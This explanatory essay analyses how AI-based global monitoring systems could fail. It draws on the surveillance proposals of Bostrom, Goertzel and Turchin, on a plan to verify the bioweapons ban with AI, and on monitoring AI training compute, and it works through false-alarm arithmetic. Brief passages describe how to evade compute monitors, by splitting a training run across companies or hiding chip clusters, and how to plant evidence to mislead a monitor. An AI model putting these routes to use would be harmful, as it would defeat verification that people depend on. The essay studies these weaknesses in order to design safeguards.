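# How AI-based global monitoring systems can fail, and what can limit the damage

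## What AI-based global monitoring is and why it has been proposed

AI-based global monitoring means using artificial intelligence to watch people, laboratories, data centres or states for signs of a coming catastrophe, and to trigger a response when they appear. A monitoring system consists of the sensors, the AI that assesses their data, the human review, the response, and the body that runs the system. Much of what can go wrong lies outside the software.

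Proposals for AI-based global monitoring range from a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance everywhere and a mandate lasting two centuries, to software that helps treaty inspectors sort through records. People have made most of these proposals because they worry that some technologies will make mass destruction so easy, or so tempting, that punishing the culprits afterwards is no use. This worry is already a practical one in biology. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, warned in 2026 in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen.

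### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the worry its best-known form by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn one.

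He illustrates this with the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The method could not be kept secret, because other physicists would rediscover it. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Some of the millions of people able to use the method would do so, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and destroy many cities.

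Bostrom's hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who prepare a forbidden act. States also have no dependable way to solve problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks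 it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

How much surveillance would help depends on the kind of vulnerability. It would help most with what Bostrom calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, or "easy nukes", where lone individuals could do the damage and the police would have to stop nearly all of them. In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful states with a strong reason to strike first. Closer surveillance of their own citizens would do little to stop them, and Bostrom thinks it might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. Type-2b covers harms that build up from many small acts, such as a far more severe form of global warming. Emissions accumulate slowly enough for a state to hold polluters to account afterwards. In Type-0, a technology carries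 a hidden risk that nobody intends, so a search for suspicious behaviour would not reveal it.

Bostrom considers other remedies before surveillance. He argues that halting technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and that deterrence does not work on people who will accept any punishment. Reducing the number of people with destructive motives sounds more promising, but he estimates that halving it would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to destroy civilisation with a new technology, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude across a wide range as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the range spans three to six orders, that shift changes the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

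The remaining option is extremely reliable policing that can stop an attack before it happens, combined with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. If one country declined, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, someone there could release a pathogen, and a single release could kill billions.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software finds something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer"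 (the Orwellian names are deliberate) watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. That is about US$1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The US$140 figure is a supposition about where falling prices for cameras, storage and computing may lead, and he does not break it down into tags, data centres and officers' salaries. Making the system work as advertised is most of the difficulty, but if it did, he adds, it could even save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

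Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball comes into view before building a surveillance system of this kind. The system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might then work out how anybody could use it to kill on a vast scale. He therefore discusses building the capability early and leaving it largely unused. This carries a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only need to switch the system on. One safeguard he suggests is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information that the task requires. He leaves the likelihood of achieving this in practice for further study.

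Bostrom also offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance on this scale, which could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority pursue anyone with unpopular beliefs. He says very little about the drawbacks because he thinks most readers already know them. He argues that the case for such a system grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but nobody has a good estimate of that probability. The paper gives a reason to take monitoring seriously, but it does not show that anyone should build the Panopticon.

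### Guardians, AI police and limited monitors

Other proposals differ mainly in how much control they would give the machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), would give it the most. His AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, a gap he regards as mild. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a massive force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people work out how to safely reach the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. Built-in goals would restrain it, including an obligation to hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

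Goertzel concedes that the idea is odious and compares it in this respect to government. He also raises the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, too late to undo the mistake, and replies only with "Oops."

A guardian that intelligent would itself be very hard to control, so the researcher Alexey Turchin proposes something weaker in *Narrow AI Nanny*. His "AI police" would consist of narrow AI, software that performs particular tasks well but lacks general intelligence, and would rely on enormous quantities of data. It would predict and stop the actions of terrorists and of anyone building an unauthorised superintelligence. Turchin expects the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower to first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, and then to impose the surveillance. He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic".

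In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), Turchin, Denkenberger and Green place the AI police on a four-level scale. The lowest level is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large data-driven system produced by an international project, possibly with a digital copy of a human mind in charge. The third is the AI police, "a net of narrow AIs", and the fourth is Goertzel's guardian. They think an AI Nanny may require a united world government, which they consider unlikely to arise peacefully under present conditions. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of a smaller version of the AI police, "policing agents" that watch only other AI systems and intervene when behaviour crosses a preset threshold. It adds that harmful behaviour is difficult to define because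 many AI systems are opaque, and that the policing agents could themselves be used for abuse.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses a broader term that also covers modest designs. It defines an existential safety system as any somewhat autonomous unit of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect the global public from dangers on the scale of human extinction. The paper gives four possible mandates: tracking which groups or regions are acquiring the means to build destructive technology, forecasting hazardous inventions, predicting catastrophic conflicts between states, companies or AI systems, and helping to issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems. The first three only involve warning human authorities, whereas a shutdown command acts on the world directly, so a mistaken one does harm at once. AI is not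 strictly necessary for any of these tasks, and Critch and Krueger suggest that some government agencies may already qualify as existential safety systems.

Critch and Krueger value such systems for the other activities that safety would make possible. They warn that anything able to monitor or affect the safety of the whole world has great potential for influence, and that misusing it, by accident or on purpose, could do serious harm. They expect strong pressure to give a diverse group of countries a share in governing it. If the countries cannot agree, no system may be built, which Critch and Krueger also count as a loss.

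The most limited designs cover only one treaty or one kind of attack. Their usual purpose is verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Turchin et al. take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities, and note that when inspection fails, enforcement falls to coalitions of states with sanctions or armies. The ban on biological weapons binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). According to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, the United States proposed in September 2025 to fill this gap with AI-based verification.

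No AI Nanny, global AI police force or High-tech Panopticon exists. Existing systems are partial, and none monitors the whole world for every kind of catastrophe. Besides the nuclear inspectors, the United States and Russia operate satellites and radars that warn of missile launches. In the European Union, algorithms check air passengers' booking records against databases and preset criteria. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists several police departments in the United States that have used software to predict crime, and China's Social Credit System, which aggregates data to score behaviour. Turchin describes China's use of surveillance against ordinary crime as a similar but more limited version of his AI police. These partial systems are the best evidence available on how a larger one would behave, because they have been used in practice.

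### One case through the chain

Imagine the High-tech Panopticon in operation, and a woman who grows yeast in her garage to brew beer.

Her case begins with a rule that the system's designers wrote years earlier. They wanted to stop anyone from starting a pandemic, but software cannot apply that goal directly, so they told the system to look for anyone who grows disease-causing microbes outside a licensed laboratory. That rule catches a village doctor who cultures a patient's bacteria to choose the right antibiotic, but not a licensed scientist who complies with it while planning mass murder. This mismatch between the objective or rule a system is given and what its designers wanted is called misspecification, and better cameras would not fix it.

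The brewer's tag uploads pictures of flasks, a pipette and an incubator, but the pictures cannot show which organism is in the flasks. From this evidence, the AI estimates a 2 per cent probability that she is preparing a weapon. The system raises a flag or acts when the estimated probability of a threat is above a set level, called the threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the system flags her, marking her case as a possible violation. She has broken no rule and threatens nobody, so the flag is a false alarm.

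Her neighbour really is growing a dangerous pathogen, but he has made the room look like a kitchen, and the software gives him 0.5 per cent. His case is a miss, meaning a real violation or threat that the system does not flag. The designers could catch him by lowering the threshold, but the system would then also flag many more people who brew, pickle or bake.

The number of innocent people flagged for each real threat depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that are real threats. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. When real threats are this rare, even a small error rate produces many innocent suspects. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes the same point about air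 travel, where a screening system with a very low rate of false alarms will still flag far more innocent passengers than terrorists.

Thresholds can also determine who is punished. One extreme measure that Bostrom says a frightened state might adopt is jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The two figures nearly match, because if each prisoner has exactly a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, there are on average 99 innocent prisoners for each guilty one. At a hundred to one, imprisoning all 8,000 plotters would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

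The brewer's flag goes to a freedom officer. Bostrom suggests in a note that 100 randomly chosen citizens could instead watch anonymised footage, which the authorities would receive if at least ten voted to investigate. Either way, a person may clear her within a minute, perhaps after asking her to hold a flask up to the camera, and the false alarm then does her very little harm. It does far more harm if the officer has a thousand other flags waiting and simply accepts the machine's estimate. An inspector or a rapid response unit may arrive, and if she refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the officer can have her arrested.

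Finally, suppose most people come to think the rule about licences is foolish. Ordinarily they could campaign against it and vote to repeal it. But the body that runs the monitor can see who is organising the campaign, and if it can also stop them, the rule may survive whatever the public thinks. This would be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to change, even if most people want to.

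### Routes to catastrophe

The errors in the brewer's street are small, but the same kinds of error on a global scale could cause the sort of disaster the system is meant to prevent.

The most obvious way for a monitoring system to fail is to miss a threat. If each of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people attempted one attack, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let eight through. In the easy-nukes case, that might mean the loss of eight cities, which would be horrific but which civilisation could survive. If the weapon were a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the system would have to stop every attack to prevent those deaths.

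The monitoring system can also mistakenly act against many people or machines at once. For example, it could lead to mass imprisonment on weak evidence. Shutdown commands are also risky, because stopping every part of a system together can be dangerous even when stopping any one part is safe. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can take a sick day with little risk, but all the doctors cannot be out on the same day.

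A false warning of attack could start a war between states, and so could a monitor that works as intended. Turchin and colleagues point out that if an AI created in the United States tried to prevent the creation of another in China, international law might treat this as an act of war. They add that even the intention to build such a system might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike from a country that expected to be its target.

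The remaining route is the capture of a world government equipped with this kind of surveillance. Bostrom writes that such a government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest took control, the rulers might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. To show how this could happen long after an honest beginning, Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home. Officials switch them on only with a warrant and use them lawfully for many years, but control later passes to people who would turn them on the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

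## The evidence: what a global monitor can and cannot observe

An AI monitor can only judge the evidence that reaches it. In the home brewer's garage, the camera worked but could not show which organism was in the flask. Her neighbour might have moved his pathogen to a place that no sensor covered, and somebody with a grudge might have forged a picture of her buying anthrax. Better software helps only partly with such problems, because the evidence is already incomplete or false before the software analyses it.

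Biological weapons show all of these faults, and any plan to verify the ban on them with AI has to deal with each one.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose, not by a list of microbes or machines. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the treaty prohibits everything relevant to it unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban can therefore cover pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but the same experiment can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. If two teams grew the same bacterium in the same equipment, one to test a vaccine and the other to arm a missile, a camera would record the same work in both laboratories.

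Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some experts have concluded from this that true verification may be impossible. Under the criterion, however, a monitor can still measure quantities, even though it cannot observe intentions. A laboratory with a thousand times more of a toxin than its declared research needs would have to account for the excess. A small team at an early stage of a weapons project would not stand out in this way.

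What a monitor can observe also depends on the technology's physical form. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between biological weapons and missiles in silos. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so they can be counted by satellite. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) notes that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts to control biological weapons.

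*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that the "weapon" can now be a workflow that people assemble across several countries, using design software, synthetic DNA, repeated experiments and equipment for growing the result. There may be no single building to watch, and each step may look ordinary to someone who sees only that step. This is the best argument for using AI here, because software could compare far more records from far more places than a team of analysts could read.

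### The US proposal and the treaty talks

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead international work on enforcing the ban on biological weapons, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had refused to support a verification agreement in 2001, after years of negotiation, and had been wary of the subject ever since. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Russian president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, immediately endorsed the proposal.

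The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, looked for a plan behind the announcement and found none. He writes in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), on his blog The Trench, that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a document explaining it.

US officials finally elaborated at an event in Geneva on 15 December. The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries compile their annual reports under the treaty, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification,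 he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and his last paragraph returned to verification without mentioning AI.

Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Energy then described other uses, such as designing vaccines. The Energy Department's adviser did say that the quality of the input data is critical, which bears directly on verification. But when someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked and keep other countries' confidence in it, the speakers avoided the questions, according to The Trench.

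Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had argued eleven days earlier that diplomats should worry less about the details. He accepted the technical objections and wrote that nobody expected AI to close the treaty's verification gap by itself. He cared more that the United States and Russia, which had both often obstructed the treaty, were suddenly interested in strengthening it. He advised the other members to sustain that interest with projects that would appeal to Trump, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and treaty reporting. He also warned that the opportunity was already closing.

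Fluegel's advice is compatible with Zanders's criticism, because a vague proposal can still be politically useful. But the opening has produced little so far. At the working group's session in February 2026, the United States tried to limit future verification talks to the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy or convert existing stocks, and many delegations objected. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Guthrie's daily reports on that session, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), do not mention the US plan for AI verification.

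By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, including almost all the provisions on what the verification talks might cover. Even if they agree the rest, a conference in 2027 would still have to set up a further working group to discuss verification. The present group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of member states follows from 14 to 16 December. Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the whole process might implode without agreement.

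### Countries and laboratories that leave few records

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a more specific design than anything the US officials presented. The system would work without visits, by comparing the reports that countries submit under the treaty with scientific papers, patents, budgets, purchases and public health data. If a normally active laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, or a country began buying equipment for work with highly infectious pathogens, the system would flag the change. A human analyst would then decide whether to ask the country about it through the treaty's consultation procedure.

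The records are uneven. The article cites figures from the treaty's support unit showing that 113 countries submitted reports and 74 of them restricted access to theirs, which leaves 39 public reports. The treaty had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, so a system that relied on public reports would have one for about a fifth of the members. It would tend to flag open, wealthy countries too often and overlook those that publish little, whether from secrecy or a shortage of staff. If flags became embarrassing or damaging, every country would also have a reason to publish less.

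The article suggests starting with a voluntary one-year trial, in which each country would see the reasoning behind a flag and could reply in writing. Success would mean more complete reports, more questions resolved, wide participation and satisfied users. Those are sensible aims for a reporting tool, but a system could meet them all without being able to find a hidden weapons programme. To test that ability, the organisers would have to plant realistic traces of an imaginary programme and see whether the software found them.

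A global monitor could also check orders for synthetic DNA, since many biotechnology projects begin with one. Companies commonly compare orders with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins, but this can miss new sequences. That gap is becoming more important. Lewis notes that in August 2026 US researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. AI that estimates what a sequence does, instead of looking for a match, might catch more of the dangerous orders, but it would still cover only orders placed with companies that screen.

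### Monitoring the computing used to train AI

Limits on AI training look easier to verify. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres, which need large amounts of electricity, cooling and network capacity. Daley describes a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation.

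Inspectors under the agreement would begin with an inventory of chips and with data centres and power supplies visible from outside. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used the chips, and a jointly run secretariat would compare those records with the inventory. If the two did not match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. Hardware could also produce cryptographic proof of its use without disclosing the details of the training.

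*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), sorts such methods into six layers: security features inside the chips, two types of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, which should make it harder to evade all of them at once. However, much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

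The simplest way to hide a training run would be to use a secret cluster of chips missing from the inventory. A developer might also divide the run among several companies or countries. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, and five companies each did 3 × 10²⁵ operations of a joint run, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Each company's records would be accurate and below the threshold, so only someone who knew that the five jobs belonged together could detect the violation.

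Better algorithms cause a different problem, which arises even if nobody hides anything. Computation is a proxy for what the finished model can do. If algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, after three years a developer could reach the capability that once took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵. The run would be legal, and the monitor would correctly report that it was. Models can also gain abilities after training, when people use extra computation to run them.

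The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that the whole approach rests on a mistake (NIPP, 2026). It says AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, whereas arms control was developed for weapons that inspectors could count and cap. Daley concedes much of this. He defends monitoring training only as a source of near-term warning, since a large run is a conspicuous industrial event that leaves evidence before the model is ready. Inspectors can prevent a prohibited run only if they discover it before the developer has trained and copied the model.

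### The 1963 inspection dispute and the cost of seeing more

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work, among other things, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

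The chance that a given number of inspections will find a bomb depends on the quality of the sensors. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections, and 14 per cent with seven. If better seismometers reduced the suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Scientists cannot determine whether a 30 per cent chance of being caught is enough, and Daley writes that both governments chose their numbers of inspections by political judgement.

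Each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Daley mainly argues that AI could make this old problem worse. The records that show whether a laboratory has kept to a limit may also reveal how often it runs experiments or how reliable its country's computers are. Software can combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out much more. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI might learn from the same stored data in ten years.

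A government that fears espionage hands over less data to the monitor, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis can make up for some of the missing data, but it also makes the data the government still shares more revealing. Opponents of the agreement can point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Daley argues that improving the monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

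This mechanism is plausible, but the 1963 case shows only that governments can fail to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, not that better analysis makes agreement harder. The later history of test monitoring gives some reason for hope. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that the treaty's monitoring network is entirely remote. However, a seismometer reveals little about a country's laboratories, while computing records could reveal a great deal. The argument is therefore strongest where the same data contain both the evidence of compliance and the secrets.

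Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment would separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that such filtering would work against a hostile state, and it would not limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same with AI.

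### Mistaken and planted evidence

In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and samples of nearby soil both seemed to link it to illegal weapons. Neither showed what was happening inside the building. Lewis cites the case as an extreme example of how difficult remote verification is without consent. (He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the US accusation concerned a chemical used to make nerve agent.)

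A monitor that relies on public information must also allow for deliberate deception. In *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens (2026) uses the title phrase for false, recycled or artificially promoted material that investigators later mistake for evidence. Zanders republished the article on his blog because he sees the same problem in disputes over chemical and biological weapons. He warns in his introduction that propagandists often plant supporting claims before the incident those claims will help to explain, sometimes years before.

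The greatest danger is mistaking repetition of one claim for agreement between independent sources. Somebody posts an invented claim, other accounts repeat it, a website turns the posts into an article, and an AI summary reports that several sources support it. Suppose that each of five sources has a one in five chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. If all five copied the same post, the chance is still one in five. Software that counts them as separate sources will greatly underestimate the chance that the claim is false.

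Genuine material can mislead as well. An old video with a new caption will pass a test for AI manipulation because the footage is unaltered. AI makes misleading material harder to spot, since it can write fluent text in many languages and play down doubts when it summarises. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that fabrication is becoming easier and detection harder. The Georgetown article says that states or other groups might feed false material to a treaty monitor, either to frame an innocent laboratory or to hide signs of a real programme among so many false leads that analysts stop looking.

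Dekens illustrates his warning with hypothetical cases and does not estimate how often such deception succeeds. His advice to investigators is still useful. They should look for the earliest appearance of a claim, find out who controls the account or website, check whether the images have appeared before, and map which sources copied which. They should also state their confidence in each part of a claim separately, since they might be fairly sure where a video was filmed but have little idea when. A monitoring system could keep this history with every piece of evidence, so that a human reviewer sees one anonymous post and four copies instead of five independent sources.

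Provenance checks can show that a photograph of a fermenter is genuine, recent and from the stated address, but not what the fermenter contains. To find that out, somebody usually has to go there, take samples, read the production records and question the staff. The biological weapons treaty does not provide for routine inspections, although the UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack. Many governments are reluctant to let outsiders into laboratories that hold commercial or defence secrets, and a laboratory can clean up quickly before a visit. AI could help inspectors choose where to go and test whether a pathogen looks engineered. In Sudan, inspectors visiting before the bombing could have compared the soil result with the plant's equipment, stocks and records.

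## Detection: false alarms and misses when real threats are rare

Even genuine evidence is seldom conclusive by itself, so a monitoring system will produce both false alarms and misses at any alarm threshold. Simple arithmetic gives the expected number of each when plots are as rare as the ones that worry Bostrom.

### The chance that a flag is correct

A hypothetical system watches all eight billion people for a year, and 8,000 of them (one in a million) are plotting mass murder. During the year, the system flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and a real system would probably do worse.

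| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Everyone else | 7,999,992 | 7,991,992,008 | 7,999,992,000 |

Of about eight million flags, 7,920 are correct, or one in 1,011. The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a threat once some evidence has come in. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of real threats that the system flags) and f the false-alarm rate, then:

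P(threat, given a flag) = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of the population who are plotters and get flagged, and the denominator is the share who get flagged at all. Odds give the same answer faster. The system is 990 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 990, from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. A flagged person is therefore still almost certainly innocent, even though the flag is strong evidence of guilt.

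Catching more plotters would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the system caught every plotter, only one flag in 1,001 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one innocent person in a million each year. A second detector could provide part of that improvement, provided it did not flag the same innocent people.

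False alarms also accumulate over the years. If they fell on people at random, about 7 per cent of the population would receive at least one in a 70-year life. More probably, the system would flag the same home brewers repeatedly.

### The price of catching everyone

If one plotter can release a pathogen that kills billions, 80 misses are far too many. By Bostrom's standard, policing in such a world should make forbidden acts "virtually impossible". With 8,000 plotters, the expected number of misses is 8,000 × (1 − d), where d is the detection rate. This drops below one only when d is above 99.9875 per cent. At that rate, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one plotter. A 95 per cent chance of missing nobody requires a detection rate of about 99.9994 per cent.

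Some of the missed plotters would fail through incompetence. If nine in ten did, a detection rate of 99.875 per cent would keep the expected number of successful attacks below one. That rate is lower than would be needed if every missed plotter succeeded, but still very hard to achieve.

The number of extra false alarms from a lower threshold depends on how much the suspicion scores of plotters and innocent people overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9875 per cent increases the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to about 4 per cent. The system would then find 79 more plotters but flag over 300 million more innocent people, bringing the total flagged to about 320 million people a year.

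### When the expected costs favour acting

Somebody must also decide what probability of guilt justifies a response. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a person is a plotter. Restraining an innocent person does a harm of C_false, and leaving a plotter free does a harm of C_miss. The expected cost of restraint is therefore (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Restraint costs less when:

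p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. Bostrom's frightened state, which jails anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, acts as if a miss were 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person. That ratio is low when a miss could mean losing a city, even if many attempts would fail. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be one in 1,000,001.

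That is just below the base rate of one in a million, so under the rule, a state with no evidence about individuals would restrain everyone. Once it had the monitor's results, it could spare anyone who looked less suspicious than average. In the example, a person without a flag has about one chance in 100 million of being a plotter, so the state would restrain only the eight million people with flags.

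Whether the state can leave unflagged people alone depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and on how well the system works. If a miss were ten million times as bad, the system would have to catch at least 90 per cent of plotters. If one missed plotter would kill a billion people, and restraining an innocent person were as bad as one death, the threshold for restraining someone would fall to about a one-in-a-billion chance that they are a plotter. Everybody on Earth is above that threshold, flagged or not.

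The rule leads to this absurd result partly because it treats each person as a separate case and adds up the harms. Jailing one innocent person in a million is a grave injustice, but society would collapse if everyone were jailed, because nobody would be left to grow food. The harm per prisoner therefore rises steeply as more people are jailed.

The benefit of a wider search is also not proportional to the number of plotters it catches. If any one of 80 missed plotters could destroy civilisation, catching 40 of them would achieve very little, because the other 40 would remain. The threat from the group would end only when all 80 were caught. A state could therefore do enormous harm with a wider search and end up hardly safer.

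The rule also allows only two choices, whereas a real system would have several possible responses, each needing its own threshold. Asking the brewer to hold a flask up to the camera harms her far less than arresting her, so a much lower probability can justify it. If a response stops only a fraction e of real plots, C_miss in the formula becomes e × C_miss, which raises the threshold for that response.

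Nobody can measure how many times worse a missed attack is than a wrongful arrest, and officials who expect to be blamed only for the attack have a reason to set this ratio high. Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they think a state may not imprison someone on a one-in-a-thousand chance of guilt, whatever the stakes. The formula is still useful because it shows what ratio a proposed threshold implies, and others can then ask whether the person proposing it would defend that ratio.

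### Why nobody can establish the accuracy beforehand

These calculations assumed that the detection and false-alarm rates were known. Testers could estimate the false-alarm rate fairly quickly because innocent people are plentiful, but they would need real plots to measure the detection rate.

If the system's true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all of n independent plots is (1 − m)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/n. So if the system has caught all n plots, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

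A detection rate of 99.9875 per cent means a miss rate of 0.000125. To demonstrate it with 95 per cent confidence, the system would have to catch 3 ÷ 0.000125 = 24,000 real plots without missing one, which is three times the number of plotters in the example. If it missed one and people survived to continue the test, the requirement would rise to about 38,000 plots.

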